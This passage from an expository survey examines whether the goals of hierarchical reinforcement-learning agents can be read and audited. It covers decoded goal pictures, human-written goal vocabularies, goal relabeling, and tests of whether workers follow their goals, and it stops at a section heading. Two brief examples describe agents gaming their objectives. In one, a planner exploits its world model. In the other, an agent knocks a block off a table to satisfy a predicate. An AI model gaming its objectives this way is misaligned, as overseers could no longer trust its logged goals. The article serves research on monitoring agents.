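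In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with an inventory at the bottom of the screen, the decoded goals showed more wood in the inventory, then a pickaxe and a sword. Later goals showed a cave, where the agent could find stone, and at nightfall a small cave or island where it could hide from monsters. In Walker, where a simulated two-legged body has to walk, the goals showed the body leaning forward with both feet off the ground above a shifting floor pattern, and the worker supplied the leg movements.

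The pictures were less informative in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes. In one task, the agent is teleported to a random place each time it collects the reward object, and the goal pictures showed the animation that plays at that moment. They therefore showed that the goal was to collect the reward, but not which route to take. In the video game Pong, the pictures showed a higher score. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often selects goals like these when the worker can easily learn the task. Such goals are easy to understand, and the worker may well be pursuing them, but they mostly restate the task. The worker's network determines how to reach them, so someone reading the log learns little more than they would from a flat agent.

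Hafner and colleagues claim that decoding goals "provides some transparency" and may let people audit failures afterwards. They add that it may also allow intervention in some situations, if a person or program can monitor the goals. They do not present Director as a solution to safety problems, and they did not test how well such audits would work.

### What the pictures leave out

A still image can't show speed, but Hafner and colleagues point out that goal vectors can contain it. They think the Walker manager probably selects a high forward speed along with the leaning pose. If so, two goals with the same picture could lead to different movements. A state also summarises earlier observations, so a goal vector may include information about the past that a single frame can't show.

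Each picture shows a whole scene without marking which parts matter. In Crafter, the pictures included both the inventory and the surrounding land, but the manager generally focused less on specifying the land. Someone who didn't know this could see extra wood in the inventory and a lake in the background, and conclude that the agent was heading for the lake. In a DMLab task with balloons to collect, the worker reached the balloons in the goal pictures even when the wall textures didn't match. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future work could use masks, which would let the manager set targets for only the relevant parts of a state. Logging the masks would also show readers which parts those were.

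A picture of a purple wall also does not show whether the manager chose that goal for reward or for novelty. In the ant mazes, the agent receives no task reward until the robot first touches the target, so until then only novelty guides the manager. Director learns separate estimates of the future task reward and future novelty from each state. Because a goal vector has the same form as a state, researchers could log both estimates for each goal. These would show how much reward and novelty the agent expects from being in that state. They would not fully explain the manager's choice, because they help train the manager but are not used when it selects a code.

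The pictures also change over training. Early on, the manager in the ant maze selected more intermediate goals on the way to the target than it did later. It still produces a code every eight steps, so the later codes presumably represent fewer different places. Hafner and colleagues explain that the manager can select fewer intermediate goals because the worker learns to reach more distant ones. But the worker might also have come to rely less on the goal, as policies trained on distant goals did in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, and this would produce the same pictures. Either way, the goals show less of the route as the agent becomes more skilled.

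### The work of reading the goals

An ant maze episode lasts 3,000 steps, so setting a goal every eight steps produces 375 goals, each decoded into a picture. The robot takes 50 steps per second, so the episode takes one minute and a new picture appears every 0.16 seconds, too fast for anyone to read live. Reviewing them afterwards at five seconds per picture would take about 31 minutes.

Software could do a first pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless goals. It would then raise an average of 3.75 false alarms over an episode's 375 goals. If the errors were independent, only 2.3% of harmless episodes would pass without a false alarm. To average one false alarm every ten episodes, the checker could wrongly flag only about one harmless goal in 3,750.

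Consecutive goals are probably often similar, so errors would cluster. Merging repeated goals would then reduce the number of alarms, but it could hide a brief change of goal, which may be what an auditor needs to find.

Auditing a known failure is easier, because the auditor can work backwards from it. The last 20 goals before a fall cover only 160 steps, or 3.2 seconds. The auditor still needs to know how far ahead the manager normally sets goals. Director's manager can select goals much more than eight steps away, and it often learns to select the most distant ones the worker can reach. The robot will often not reach the pictured goal before the next one arrives, so a missed goal alone is not a sign of a fault.

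### Goals that come from prediction

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) demonstrates decoded goals on a real robot arm. Its system, HWM, replaces the manager and worker policies with two planners that search through the predictions of learned world models, much as in LeCun's proposal. HWM needs no task reward. A person gives it an image of the desired result, such as a cup in its new position, and the arm's position in that image.

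The system first encodes the current image and the target image as latent vectors. The upper planner uses macro-actions, each of which summarises a stretch of arm movement in four numbers. It searches for the sequence of two macro-actions whose predicted final state is closest to the target. The predicted state after the first macro-action becomes the goal for the lower planner, which searches for basic movements that should bring the arm there. The robot makes one movement and takes a new image, and then both planners start again.

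An HWM goal is therefore a forecast. As with LeCun's planner, designers could log the rejected plans to show part of why the planner chose a goal, but in the robot experiments the upper planner searched about 45,000 sequences for each goal, in 15 rounds of 3,000 candidates.

With this hierarchy, the robot picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70% of trials (35 of 50), and it succeeded with a box in 60%. A flat planner that used the same kind of lower-level world model and the same training data scored 0% on both tasks. Picking something up often requires first moving away from the final position, so a planner that tries only to get closer to the target image gets stuck. The 50 cup trials were not fully independent, because they repeated ten arrangements five times each. The robot succeeded at least four times in seven of the arrangements, once in another, and never in the remaining two.

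The researchers also prepared images of the point where the arm should grasp the object and gave them to the flat planner as intermediate targets. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. They changed only the target, so this is good evidence that the goal drives the lower planner's behaviour. Hafner and colleagues' demonstrations with Director included no comparable test.

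HWM's goal pictures come from a decoder that the researchers trained separately to reconstruct real camera images from their latent vectors. They used the decoder only for display, not for planning. In their maze experiments, they instead trained a small network to read the agent's x and y coordinates from the latent state, and plotted the plan as a path. Coordinates give a reader less information than a picture does, but also less to misinterpret.

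A sharp picture doesn't always mean a good goal either. When the researchers used smaller macro-actions, the predicted states became noisier and their pictures blurrier, but the predictions often still preserved what planning needed, such as whether the gripper was touching an object. With larger macro-actions, the upper planner had more freedom but set goals that were harder for the lower planner to reach. Macro-actions of four numbers worked best for the robot arm.

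### Why a plausible picture can mislead

A decoder learns to draw images, while a worker learns to earn its own reward, so they may respond to different parts of the same vector. Suppose g is a goal and d is a change to it that the decoder ignores:

decoder(g + d) = decoder(g)

worker(a | s, g + d) ≠ worker(a | s, g)

The two goals have the same picture but lead to different actions. The speed in the Walker goals may be an example.

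The opposite can happen too, when a picture contains details that hardly affect the worker. Imagine a goal with only two numbers, position along a corridor and wall colour, and suppose the manager selects (3, 0). Director's reward formula gives these results:

| State reached | Error | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | none | 1.00 |
| (3, 1) | colour wrong by 1 | 0.90 |
| (2, 0) | position wrong by 1 | 0.67 |

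An error in position lowers the worker's reward more than three times as much as an equal error in colour, because the goal's colour value is zero and adds nothing to the product. The decoder still has to draw the wall in some colour, so a reader can't tell from the picture that the colour barely matters. A reward based on plain distance would penalise both errors equally. That kind of reward worked substantially worse in Hafner and colleagues' experiments, and they suspect this is because it doesn't allow goals to leave parts of the state unspecified.

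Researchers can measure some of what a goal vector contains. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked up to four world models, each predicting further ahead in its own latent space. In an ant maze, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to recover facts about the ant from the vectors at each level. The ant's position was easy to recover at every level, but its body pose was harder to recover at higher levels.

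In pictures decoded from the higher levels, the ant still has legs, but their pose is less distinct. The lower planner compares its predictions with the goal in the upper level's space, so a detail missing from that space can't be part of the goal, even if it appears in the picture. Someone with the probe results would know not to rely much on the position of the legs. Zhang and colleagues found little of this selective loss in tasks where a robot handles objects, so researchers would need to run the probes again for each new environment.

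A decoder can also learn to hide a model's errors. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added an upper planner to an existing flat system, LeWorldModel. They trained a decoder to draw a future frame o from its true latent vector z, and also from the upper model's prediction of that vector, ẑ:

decoder's loss = ‖D(z) − o‖² + 0.5 ‖D(ẑ) − o‖²

The second term rewards the decoder for drawing the correct frame even when the predicted vector is somewhat wrong. In validation, pictures from predicted vectors scored 0.98 for structural similarity to the real frames, and pictures from true vectors scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the system had to push a T-shaped block to a target 50 steps away, the basic hierarchical version succeeded in 38.7% of episodes and the flat version in 52.7%.

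Those similarity scores came from predictions based on recorded movements. When the upper planner selected its own macro-actions, the goal pictures became diffuse and objects were hard to locate. This helped Caselli and colleagues find the fault, which was that the planner was exploiting the upper model by selecting macro-actions unlike those in training. The predicted end of the plan had an error of only 0.011, compared with 0.216 for recorded movements, so someone who checked only the predicted outcome would have preferred the faulty plan. But the intermediate state, which served as the lower planner's goal, had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for recorded movements.

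Caselli and colleagues tested the diagnosis suggested by the pictures by giving the lower planner true future states as goals. It succeeded in 73.3% of episodes, which supported the diagnosis. They then kept the upper planner's search close to macro-actions from the training data, which made the goal pictures sharper. Combining this with a fixed sequence of goals for each episode raised success to 64.0%, so in this case clearer pictures went with better control.

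The decoder's accuracy limits what anyone can conclude from its pictures. *LePlanner* (2026) reports near-perfect reconstruction in a simple two-room environment, so a strange picture there probably reflects the world model. Its decoder for the block-pushing task is good enough to locate the objects, but the paper warns against treating blur as evidence about the model. In a block-lifting task from *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), some pictures omitted or misplaced irrelevant blocks. The paper attributes the misplaced blocks to "the decoder hallucinating".

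Training the world model to produce vectors that decode well might make the picture match the vector more closely, but it can make the system worse at its task. *DINO-WM* (2024), which describes one of the world models that HWM builds on, trains its decoder separately and reports that performance fell when the decoder's errors also trained the predictor. Director's world model does learn from image errors, so its states have to retain much of what is visible, but the worker may still not respond to everything in the picture.

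### What selected episodes can establish

The Director paper illustrates the agent's goals with a few episodes, mostly ones in which the worker follows them. These episodes are enough to show that an agent can learn legible goals without people defining them in advance.

A single plausible picture is much weaker evidence. Director's autoencoder learns from visited states, and its training encourages it to use all its codes, so a random code would probably also look like a scene from the environment when decoded. A fairer test would mix pictures of random codes with pictures of the manager's chosen goals, and ask people who don't know which are which to judge how well each suits the situation.

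Testing the claim about audits requires failed episodes. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* includes some and labels them as failures, so readers can compare the goals in good and bad runs. Caselli and colleagues came closer to an actual audit, since they used pictures to investigate a system that performed badly. But they also had to measure prediction error and swap the goals to identify the cause.

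Example episodes can't establish how often the goal pictures are misleading unless researchers choose the episodes at random. If ten randomly chosen episodes all had accurate pictures, the true share of episodes with misleading ones could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen episodes with no misleading pictures. Episodes chosen because their goals look sensible can't provide such a limit, however many there are.

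## Agents whose goals come from a vocabulary written by people

Designers can avoid decoding altogether by restricting the manager to goals that already mean something to people, such as "pick up the red block". They write the permitted goals, or a grammar that generates them, and a checker that returns 1 if a state satisfies a goal and 0 if it doesn't. In several of these agents, the worker earns its reward at the moment the checker's answer changes:

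worker's reward = 1 if check(s, g) = 0 and check(s′, g) = 1, otherwise 0

The checker prevents the renaming described earlier. A manager and worker that swapped the meanings of "red" and "green" could still complete the task, but the worker would get no reward because it would keep picking up the wrong block by the checker's standard. The goals are readable from the start, but people have to do more work, and the record can contain only what they thought to include.

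### Skills named in words

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained an agent in Minecraft to follow two-word instructions. Four verbs (find, get, put and stack) and six block colours make 24 tasks. The agent learns the verbs in that order, adding a level for each, and each new level can give instructions to the one below. To stack two blue blocks, the top level issues "Get blue", "Find blue" and "Put blue". "Get blue" is in turn broken down into "Find blue" and a basic action, "turn left".

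The upper levels can use older skills only through these phrases, so Shu and colleagues claim that the agent "can always provide a human-interpretable description of its choices". The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accepted this and called the agent inherently interpretable. But at each step a switch network decides whether to issue an instruction or take a basic action directly. Direct actions have no phrase of their own, so the only recorded reason for "turn left" is the instruction "Get blue".

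The agent's choice of instruction also depends on the previous instruction. The agent estimates from successful episodes how often each instruction followed the previous one, and multiplies these frequencies by its network's scores for the instructions. Researchers could log both factors to see when the agent chose an instruction mainly because it usually follows the previous one.

Using phrases did not hurt performance. When Shu and colleagues removed the wall between the two training rooms, the agent picked up the right block in 65% of episodes, compared with 45% for a flat agent. When they added distracting blocks that were absent in training, the agent succeeded in 94% of episodes and the flat agent in 29%. The method required extra work from people, who had to define each task's reward and decide which skills to add at each stage.

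*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses whole sentences as goals. The worker pushes objects around until a statement about the scene becomes true, for example that a red ball is in front of a blue cube. As well as a checker, this requires a describer that supplies sentences that are true of a given state. Either can be a program, a person or a model that answers questions about images. If the worker fails to carry out an instruction, training can replace the instruction with a sentence that is true of the result. As with hindsight experience replay, only a log made during the run preserves the original instruction.

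Jiang and colleagues train the worker separately from the manager and reward it only for carrying out instructions, so the two levels can't develop a private code. They argue that language makes failures easier to recognise and diagnose, but the experiments they list among their contributions concern learning and generalisation. A sentence such as "there is a red ball in front of a blue cube" is less specific than a target state, because many arrangements of the objects satisfy it. Many sentences can also express the same instruction, so a change of wording in the log may not mean that the instruction changed.

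Large robot models now generate their own language goals. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that people can read and correct these goals, but the robot still needs a reliable link between words and objects, and feedback on what it actually did.

### Predicates for a robot arm

A predicate is a statement about particular objects that is either true or false. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm with three spatial predicates (close, above and in-bin) and one for touch (holding). A goal is a list of their values, so "red on top of green" includes above(red, green) = 1. The manager is a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of subtasks that turns the current values into the desired ones.

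The plan for clearing four blocks off a desk has eight entries: pick up the red block, put it in the bin, pick up the green block, and so on. A person can read the whole plan before the arm moves, change the order, or move some of the blocks themselves.

Across eight tasks, this hierarchical agent completed 90% to 100% of episodes, while a flat agent with the same predicates completed 0% to 80%. But people gave the hierarchical agent more help by choosing the subtasks its worker practised and describing them to the planner. The results show that an agent can perform well with a readable vocabulary, but not that readability caused the good performance.

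The flat agent scored 80% on a task that required moving two blocks apart, which it learned to do by knocking one off the table. The goal close(red, green) = 0 holds whether the second block is across the table or on the floor. The hierarchical agent lifted the block and set it down gently, but the two outcomes would have looked the same in a log of predicates.

Someone also has to decide how near counts as "close". Prakash and colleagues assumed that software could compute every predicate from the blocks' known positions, but they suggest that an agent working from images could learn the predicates from a small amount of labelled data. A network would then classify each predicate as true or false, and its errors would enter the record as facts.

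### Rules about rooms and keys

Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, let the agent learn logical rules about its goals. An expert supplies the predicates, such as "room X contains a key of colour C", and the environment reports which are true. The robot has to reach a target room in a grid of 16, and locks block some of the corridors. Inductive logic programming, a method that searches for rules consistent with successes and failures, produced rules equivalent to these:

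- The robot can reach room Y from room X if a corridor connects them.
- It can also reach Y if a lock of colour C separates them and it has a key of colour C.
- Reaching a room that contains a key of colour C gives the robot that key.

A record might then read "reach room 6, obtain red key, reach room 7". The rules explain why room 6 came before room 7, which a list of goals alone cannot do. In a second environment, where the robot had to visit coloured circles, the learned rules correctly placed yellow after red and black after grey, an order the agent did not have at the start.

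These rules describe what is possible but don't show which option the manager will choose. If two rooms contain red keys, both satisfy the rules, and the manager chooses between them using learned values. Those values include a penalty, absent from the rules, for any subtask that the worker completes less than 90% of the time, so the manager may avoid a room because the worker cannot yet reach it reliably. During training the manager also selects some goals at random, in 30% of choices at first and 3% later, and those entries don't reflect its learned values.

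Xu and Fekri's agent needed about 40% less experience than an ordinary hierarchical agent. They didn't compare it with a flat agent, because they considered the result obvious.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, reduced the labour further. People supply only labels for the subtasks, such as coffee, mail and office, and a way to detect when each is complete. The agent learns from the task reward to collect the coffee and the mail before going to the office. During training, however, the algorithm replaces the subtasks the manager selected with those the worker achieved, so one can't tell from the training data how often the worker failed to follow the manager.

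### Goals that are positions

Goals can be readable without words. In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) trained a simulated arm to move a cube to a target. The manager picks an intermediate position for the cube, shown on screen as a green dot. In the example frames, the dot is roughly halfway to the target. Early in training, dots can appear inside the table or in the air, but in the pushing task the manager learned to place them on the tabletop.

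The designers only had to decide that a goal would be a position. The agent learned slightly more slowly than a flat one on the pushing task and slightly faster on a harder task that involved lifting the cube. But each log contains only one choice by the manager, because these episodes had one intermediate goal and the designers fixed the final goal to match the target.

A dot also doesn't show why the manager chose that location. Beyret and colleagues therefore mapped how highly the manager rates positions across the table, so a reader can compare the chosen dot with the alternatives. When they applied the method to a robot hand turning a cube, the goals were orientations, and it was harder to tell whether they made sense. In one episode, the hand missed its intermediate goal but still reached the final one.

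### Managers made of rules

The agents above that learn to choose goals use a network or learned values to do so, but several systems from 2026 use rules or a planner instead. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) derives its manager's rules from demonstrations. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a symbolic planner selects each goal and updates its model of the world when the worker reports something new. A log of those updates would show why a plan changed.

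Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, examined such a manager in more detail. Their system, NEXUS, plays the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Each of its three skills is a neural network with its own reward. At every step, a short program selects one:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
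2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The log could therefore read "rescue divers, because a diver is available and no enemy is close", which is the manager's complete reason for its choice. The logs of HIRO, FuN and Director don't contain complete reasons for their managers' choices.

NUDGE, an earlier agent that applies rules directly to basic actions, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions for the same game, while NEXUS needs four rules with four conditions. But most of NUDGE's rules cover aiming, dodging and steering towards divers, which NEXUS handles with neural skills. NEXUS's program is easier to read partly because it omits these details.

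Emunds and colleagues also tested a mixed version, in which rules permit several skills and a learned network picks among them. The agent spent about 20% of its steps rescuing divers, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. Because fighting is always permitted, the network had a choice in at least two-thirds of all steps. In one frame where both fighting and rescuing were possible, the agent fought. Emunds and colleagues could only guess at the reason ("likely as the diver is near the enemy") because the learned network made the choice.

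| Agent | How it chooses | Score | Divers collected | Score with enemies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | flat neural network | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 |
| NEXUS, neural manager | network selects a skill | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 |
| NEXUS, rule-based manager | rules select a skill | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 |
| NEXUS, mixed manager | rules permit skills, network selects | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 |
| NUDGE | rules select basic actions | 47 | 4.1 | 113 |
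| BlendRL | mixes action-level rules with a neural policy | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 |

In Seaquest, the readable manager performed no worse than the neural one. In Kangaroo, it scored 1,030 and the neural manager scored 1,889, although the readable manager climbed further towards the goal described in the game's manual. BlendRL relies on many handwritten rules about basic actions, and its results varied greatly between runs.

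Of all the results in these studies, the last column comes closest to testing whether a readable reason is the real one. All the agents had trained with enemies present, and this test removed them. Without enemies, the second rule never applies, so the program should send the submarine to rescue divers instead. The number of divers collected did rise, from 12.4 to 41. Agents whose choices came entirely from a neural network scored zero.

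Much of the work was checking. A language model, GPT-4o, drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game manual, and people then dropped a skill, set distances and reordered priorities. They also changed the reward for the "fight enemies" skill. The draft rewarded reducing the number of enemies, but the final version gives +1 when the score rises and −1 when the agent loses a life, so anything else that raises the score also counts as fighting. Someone who sees only the skill's name in a log won't know this without reading the reward function.

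### What stays opaque

Saulières, whose selection of papers ends in 2024, counts the agents of Shu, Jiang, Xu and Fekri, and Beyret among the policies whose form alone explains each decision. NEXUS's rules meet that standard for the choice of skill, but none of these agents meets it for the choice of basic actions. Emunds and colleagues state that their claims cover why the agent selects a skill and what the skill is trained to achieve, but not how the agent carries it out.

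Mu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, object that in hierarchical agents the "low-level policy is still a black box policy". In their agent for text-based cooking games, a neural network instead chooses a type of action, such as "take" or "cut", and readable rules choose the specific action. The record for "dice potato" includes the facts behind that choice, for example that the potato needs dicing and the player is holding it. This makes the choice of specific action clear, but the choice to cut anything now comes from the network. The method also relies on actions that people can describe in words, unlike the forces at a robot's joints.

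A concept missing from the vocabulary can't appear in the record, however well the agent works. *Help Me Explore* (2022) describes five blocks using "close" and "above". Each goal has 30 yes-or-no values, three for each of the ten pairs of blocks, and about 70,000 combinations are physically possible. But the values stay the same if someone slides the whole arrangement across the table, and no combination can express that a block is fragile.

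More predicates would help, but a reader would have more values to check. Adding "left of" for each ordering of each pair would bring the total to 50. A goal can instead give an exact target position for every block. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared the two kinds of goal and found that agents with exact positions learned only with an additional training procedure. Exact positions also omit the relation that matters, so a reader can't tell from a list of coordinates whether the aim was to build a tower or to clear a space.

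Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, let the agent extend its vocabulary. In a grid world where it has to collect items in order, it can invent a predicate meaning "has already picked up an item of type 2" because this makes its plans more reliable. It defines each new predicate in terms of its original sensors, so people can still read it, but an agent with no sensor for fragility can't invent one for fragility.

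### Readable by construction

Most of these studies offer little evidence about interpretability beyond the design itself. Xu and Fekri write that interpretability is "automatically given by the learned logic rules", but they measured only learning speed and generalisation. Shu and colleagues show typical plans. Prakash and colleagues leave studies with people for later, as do Emunds and colleagues. The design is nearly enough to establish whether someone can read a goal such as "put the red block in the bin", but it doesn't show whether the worker is acting on that goal or whether reading it helps anyone anticipate a failure.

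The performance results are some indirect evidence of faithfulness. Prakash and colleagues' worker earns reward only for reaching the goals it receives, so it would be unlikely to complete an eight-entry plan if it ignored them. But a completion rate doesn't show what the worker does when given a goal that is unusual for the situation. A written vocabulary makes this easy to test directly. Just after the arm has picked up the red block, an experimenter could replace "put the red block in the bin" with "put the red block on the table" and count how often the block still ends up in the bin.

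## Experiments on whether agents carry out the goals they select

Replacing a goal shows whether the worker responds to it. A simpler check is to compare each goal with the states that followed to see whether the agent reached it. Most of the relevant experiments measured whether the agent completed its task, so they give only indirect evidence about whether it reached the recorded goals. The comparison fails if training has rewritten the goals.

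### Goals rewritten during training

HIRO rewrites its stored goals because the worker changes during training. Suppose that early on the manager set the goal (+4, 0), but the poorly trained worker moved the robot by (+1, +3). The manager would learn from the stored entry that setting the goal (+4, 0) moves the robot by (+1, +3), which is no longer true once the worker has improved.

To choose a replacement, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement that actually occurred, and eight random goals from around that displacement. Each candidate g̃ gets a score for how closely the current worker's actions would match the stored ones:

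score(g̃) = −½ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − worker(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is a stored action, and g̃ᵢ is the candidate adjusted for the distance already covered. The candidate with the highest score becomes the goal in the entry. In the example, that could well be (+1, +3). The entry would then show a perfectly executed goal that the manager never issued.

The correction mattered most on hard tasks. HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts at a task where a simulated ant had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% of attempts at one where the ant had to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well on easier tasks but significantly worse on these two, and a flat policy made almost no progress. HIRO's worker earns reward only for matching goals, so these success rates are indirect evidence that the goals steered it, but they don't show how often it reached a particular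 target.

*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared HIRO's correction with hindsight experience replay in a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning, but HIRO's correction helped more.

Neither kind of altered entry can replace a log made at run time. With HIRO, that log also has to include the states, because the numbers given to the worker change at every step while the target stays the same. For example, (+4, 0) becomes (+3, 0) after one step east, which a reader without the states could mistake for a change of goal.

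### Managers that keep choosing unreachable goals

Rewriting can also affect which goals the manager selects later. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when hindsight replay trains the manager as well as the worker. If the manager picks a target that the worker can't reach and the robot gets stuck on the way, hindsight replay stores the places the robot visited as if the manager had chosen them. The altered entries don't show that the original target was a bad choice, so the manager keeps selecting similar targets and wastes many decisions.

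Their method, Strict Subgoal Execution (SSE), counts a goal as reached only if the robot comes within a set distance of it, 0.5 units in the ant mazes. What the manager learns from depends on the result:

- If the worker reaches the goal, the entry contains the reward collected on the way, and the episode continues.
- If the worker fails, the entry keeps the original goal with a return of zero. The episode ends, so the manager also loses any reward it could have earned later.
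- If the worker fails after reaching some waypoints, a second entry treats the last of them as the goal and credits the reward collected up to there.

The waypoints come from a shortest-path search over a grid of positions. SSE assigns a higher path weight to places where the robot often fails, so the search finds a detour if there is one.

Hwang and colleagues tested SSE on nine tasks: five ant mazes, two mazes in which the ant has to collect keys, and two tasks for a robot arm. It learned all nine. In the maze with one key, it reached a 60% success rate after 1,658 episodes, a rate that neither of the two strongest rival methods ever reached. In a simple maze with a bottleneck, SSE needed about as many episodes as one rival (432 and 425, respectively). In the maze with two keys, SSE learned nothing when the researchers replaced its manager with a conventional one trained with hindsight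 replay.

This rule makes the goal column more reliable, because an agent on its third goal must have reached the first two. The column also becomes much shorter, since the trained agent collected both keys and reached the exit with only three goals. In mazes with a single target, the manager can select that target at the start, so the goal column repeats the task. A reader who wants to know the route then has to look at the waypoints, which are map positions and easy to read if someone logs them.

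### Computing a goal-achievement rate

The test of distance in SSE also works as a measure for other agents whose goals are target states. The goal-achievement rate is the share of issued goals that the agent reaches before the next one arrives:

goal-achievement rate = goals reached / goals issued

In this invented example, a robot receives a new goal every ten steps and can travel at most five units in that time. A goal counts as reached if the robot comes within one unit of the target.

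| Goal | Start | Target | Position after ten steps | Distance before | Distance after | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 12) | (4, 5) | 12 | 7 | no |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (4, 12) | (4, 10) | 7 | 2 | no |
| 4 | (4, 10) | (8, 10) | (8, 10) | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | (8, 10) | (8, 4) | (8, 10) | 6 | 6 | no |
| 6 | (8, 10) | (12, 10) | (5, 10) | 4 | 7 | no |

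The robot reached two of six goals, a rate of 33%. If hindsight replay had replaced each target with the robot's final position, the rate would have been 100%.

A low rate means that the goals poorly predict where the robot will be when the next goal arrives, but the worker may still be pursuing them. Under goals 2 and 3, the robot headed straight for the target at full speed and missed it only because time ran out. Director's manager often sets goals this distant, so a low rate would be normal for it.

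The other two failures need a different explanation. Under goal 5 the robot didn't move, perhaps because something was in its way. Under goal 6 it moved away from the target, which could mean that the worker ignored the goal or was taking a detour around a wall. Putting the robot back at (8, 10) with a different target would help distinguish these explanations. If it moved west again, the goal probably wasn't controlling it.

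The rate also depends on the tolerance, meaning how close the robot must come for a goal to count as reached. With a tolerance of two units, the robot would have reached three of the six goals. With five units it would have reached four, but three of those four were already within five units when the manager issued them. The rate should leave out goals the agent has already met when they are issued. In the ant mazes of Hwang and colleagues, the tolerance is 0.5 units for an intermediate goal and 5 units for the task's final target.

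A high rate of reaching goals can also mislead, because the worker might have been heading for the same place without the goal, as in the example of the doorway on the only route to the charging point. The rate could also be high because the manager sets only goals that require small movements the worker would have made anyway.

### Replacing the manager with an oracle

When a hierarchical agent fails its task, the manager may have selected bad goals or the worker may have failed to carry out good ones. Researchers can find out which by keeping the worker and replacing the manager with an oracle, a source of goals known to be good.

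In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) replaced the manager in HIQL, a hierarchical agent that learns from recorded behaviour, with an oracle. HIQL's manager selects a state for the worker to reach some steps later, such as 25 steps ahead in an ant maze. The oracle instead gave the worker the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path to the final target. On many of the eight difficult maze tasks tested, HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time. With the oracle, the same worker succeeded about 90% of the time.

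The fault lay mainly in the values from which the manager learns. HIQL estimates V(s, g), which should be higher for states closer to the final target g. The manager learns to prefer a state k steps ahead when this difference is large:

V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)

On an efficient path to the target, the difference in value between a later state and an earlier one should always be positive. When the target was far away, HIQL often got the sign wrong, so its manager learned to avoid states that would have brought the agent closer. Ahn and colleagues reduced these errors by updating the values over jumps of several steps instead of one. In one large ant maze, the share of differences with the correct sign rose from 75% to 97%, and task success rose from 4% to 75%. In a giant maze, the share rose only from 91% to 94%, but success rose from 2% to 37%.

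These errors limit what a reader can learn from logged values. A log of HIQL's values could accurately show why training favoured a goal, even if the values were higher for that goal than for a better one. The log would help a designer find the fault, but a reader who trusted the values would be misled about the best route.

The oracle's goals were close to the agent and easy to reach, so the test shows that the worker can carry out goals of that kind, but not how often it reaches the goals that HIQL's own manager selects. The log of a failed run could contain badly chosen goals, goals that the worker missed, or both.

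Caselli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Hi-LeWM, their hierarchical version of LeWorldModel, when they gave its lower planner true future states from a successful demonstration as goals. But even with these goals, the planner failed in about a quarter of episodes.

They also varied the distance to the target. The table shows the share of episodes in which each version pushed the block to its target.

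| Version | 25 steps away | 50 steps away | 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWorldModel | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, unrestricted search for goals | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, search kept close to training data | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with a fixed list of goals | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

Hierarchy helped only at the longer distances, and only when the upper planner's search stayed close to movements from the training data. The best way to use the goals also changed with distance. In the last version, the upper planner lists the goals at the start of the episode, and the system moves on to the next one after a fixed time, whether or not the block has reached the current one. A new goal in the log therefore doesn't mean that the agent reached the previous one.

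These results come from a small model with a frozen lower level, and mostly from one task. On a second task, moving a cube, even the unrestricted version did better than the flat planner at the longest distance (66.7% against 53.3%). *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, which uses a larger model, reports consistent gains on long tasks with as little as a third of the planning computation.

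A newer system, described in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026), replaces the search for goals with a small trained network. The network takes the current state, the final target and the number of steps left as input, and its output determines which intermediate goal the upper model predicts. This saves computation, but designers can no longer log rejected candidates to show part of the reason for each goal.

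### When the worker also earns the task reward

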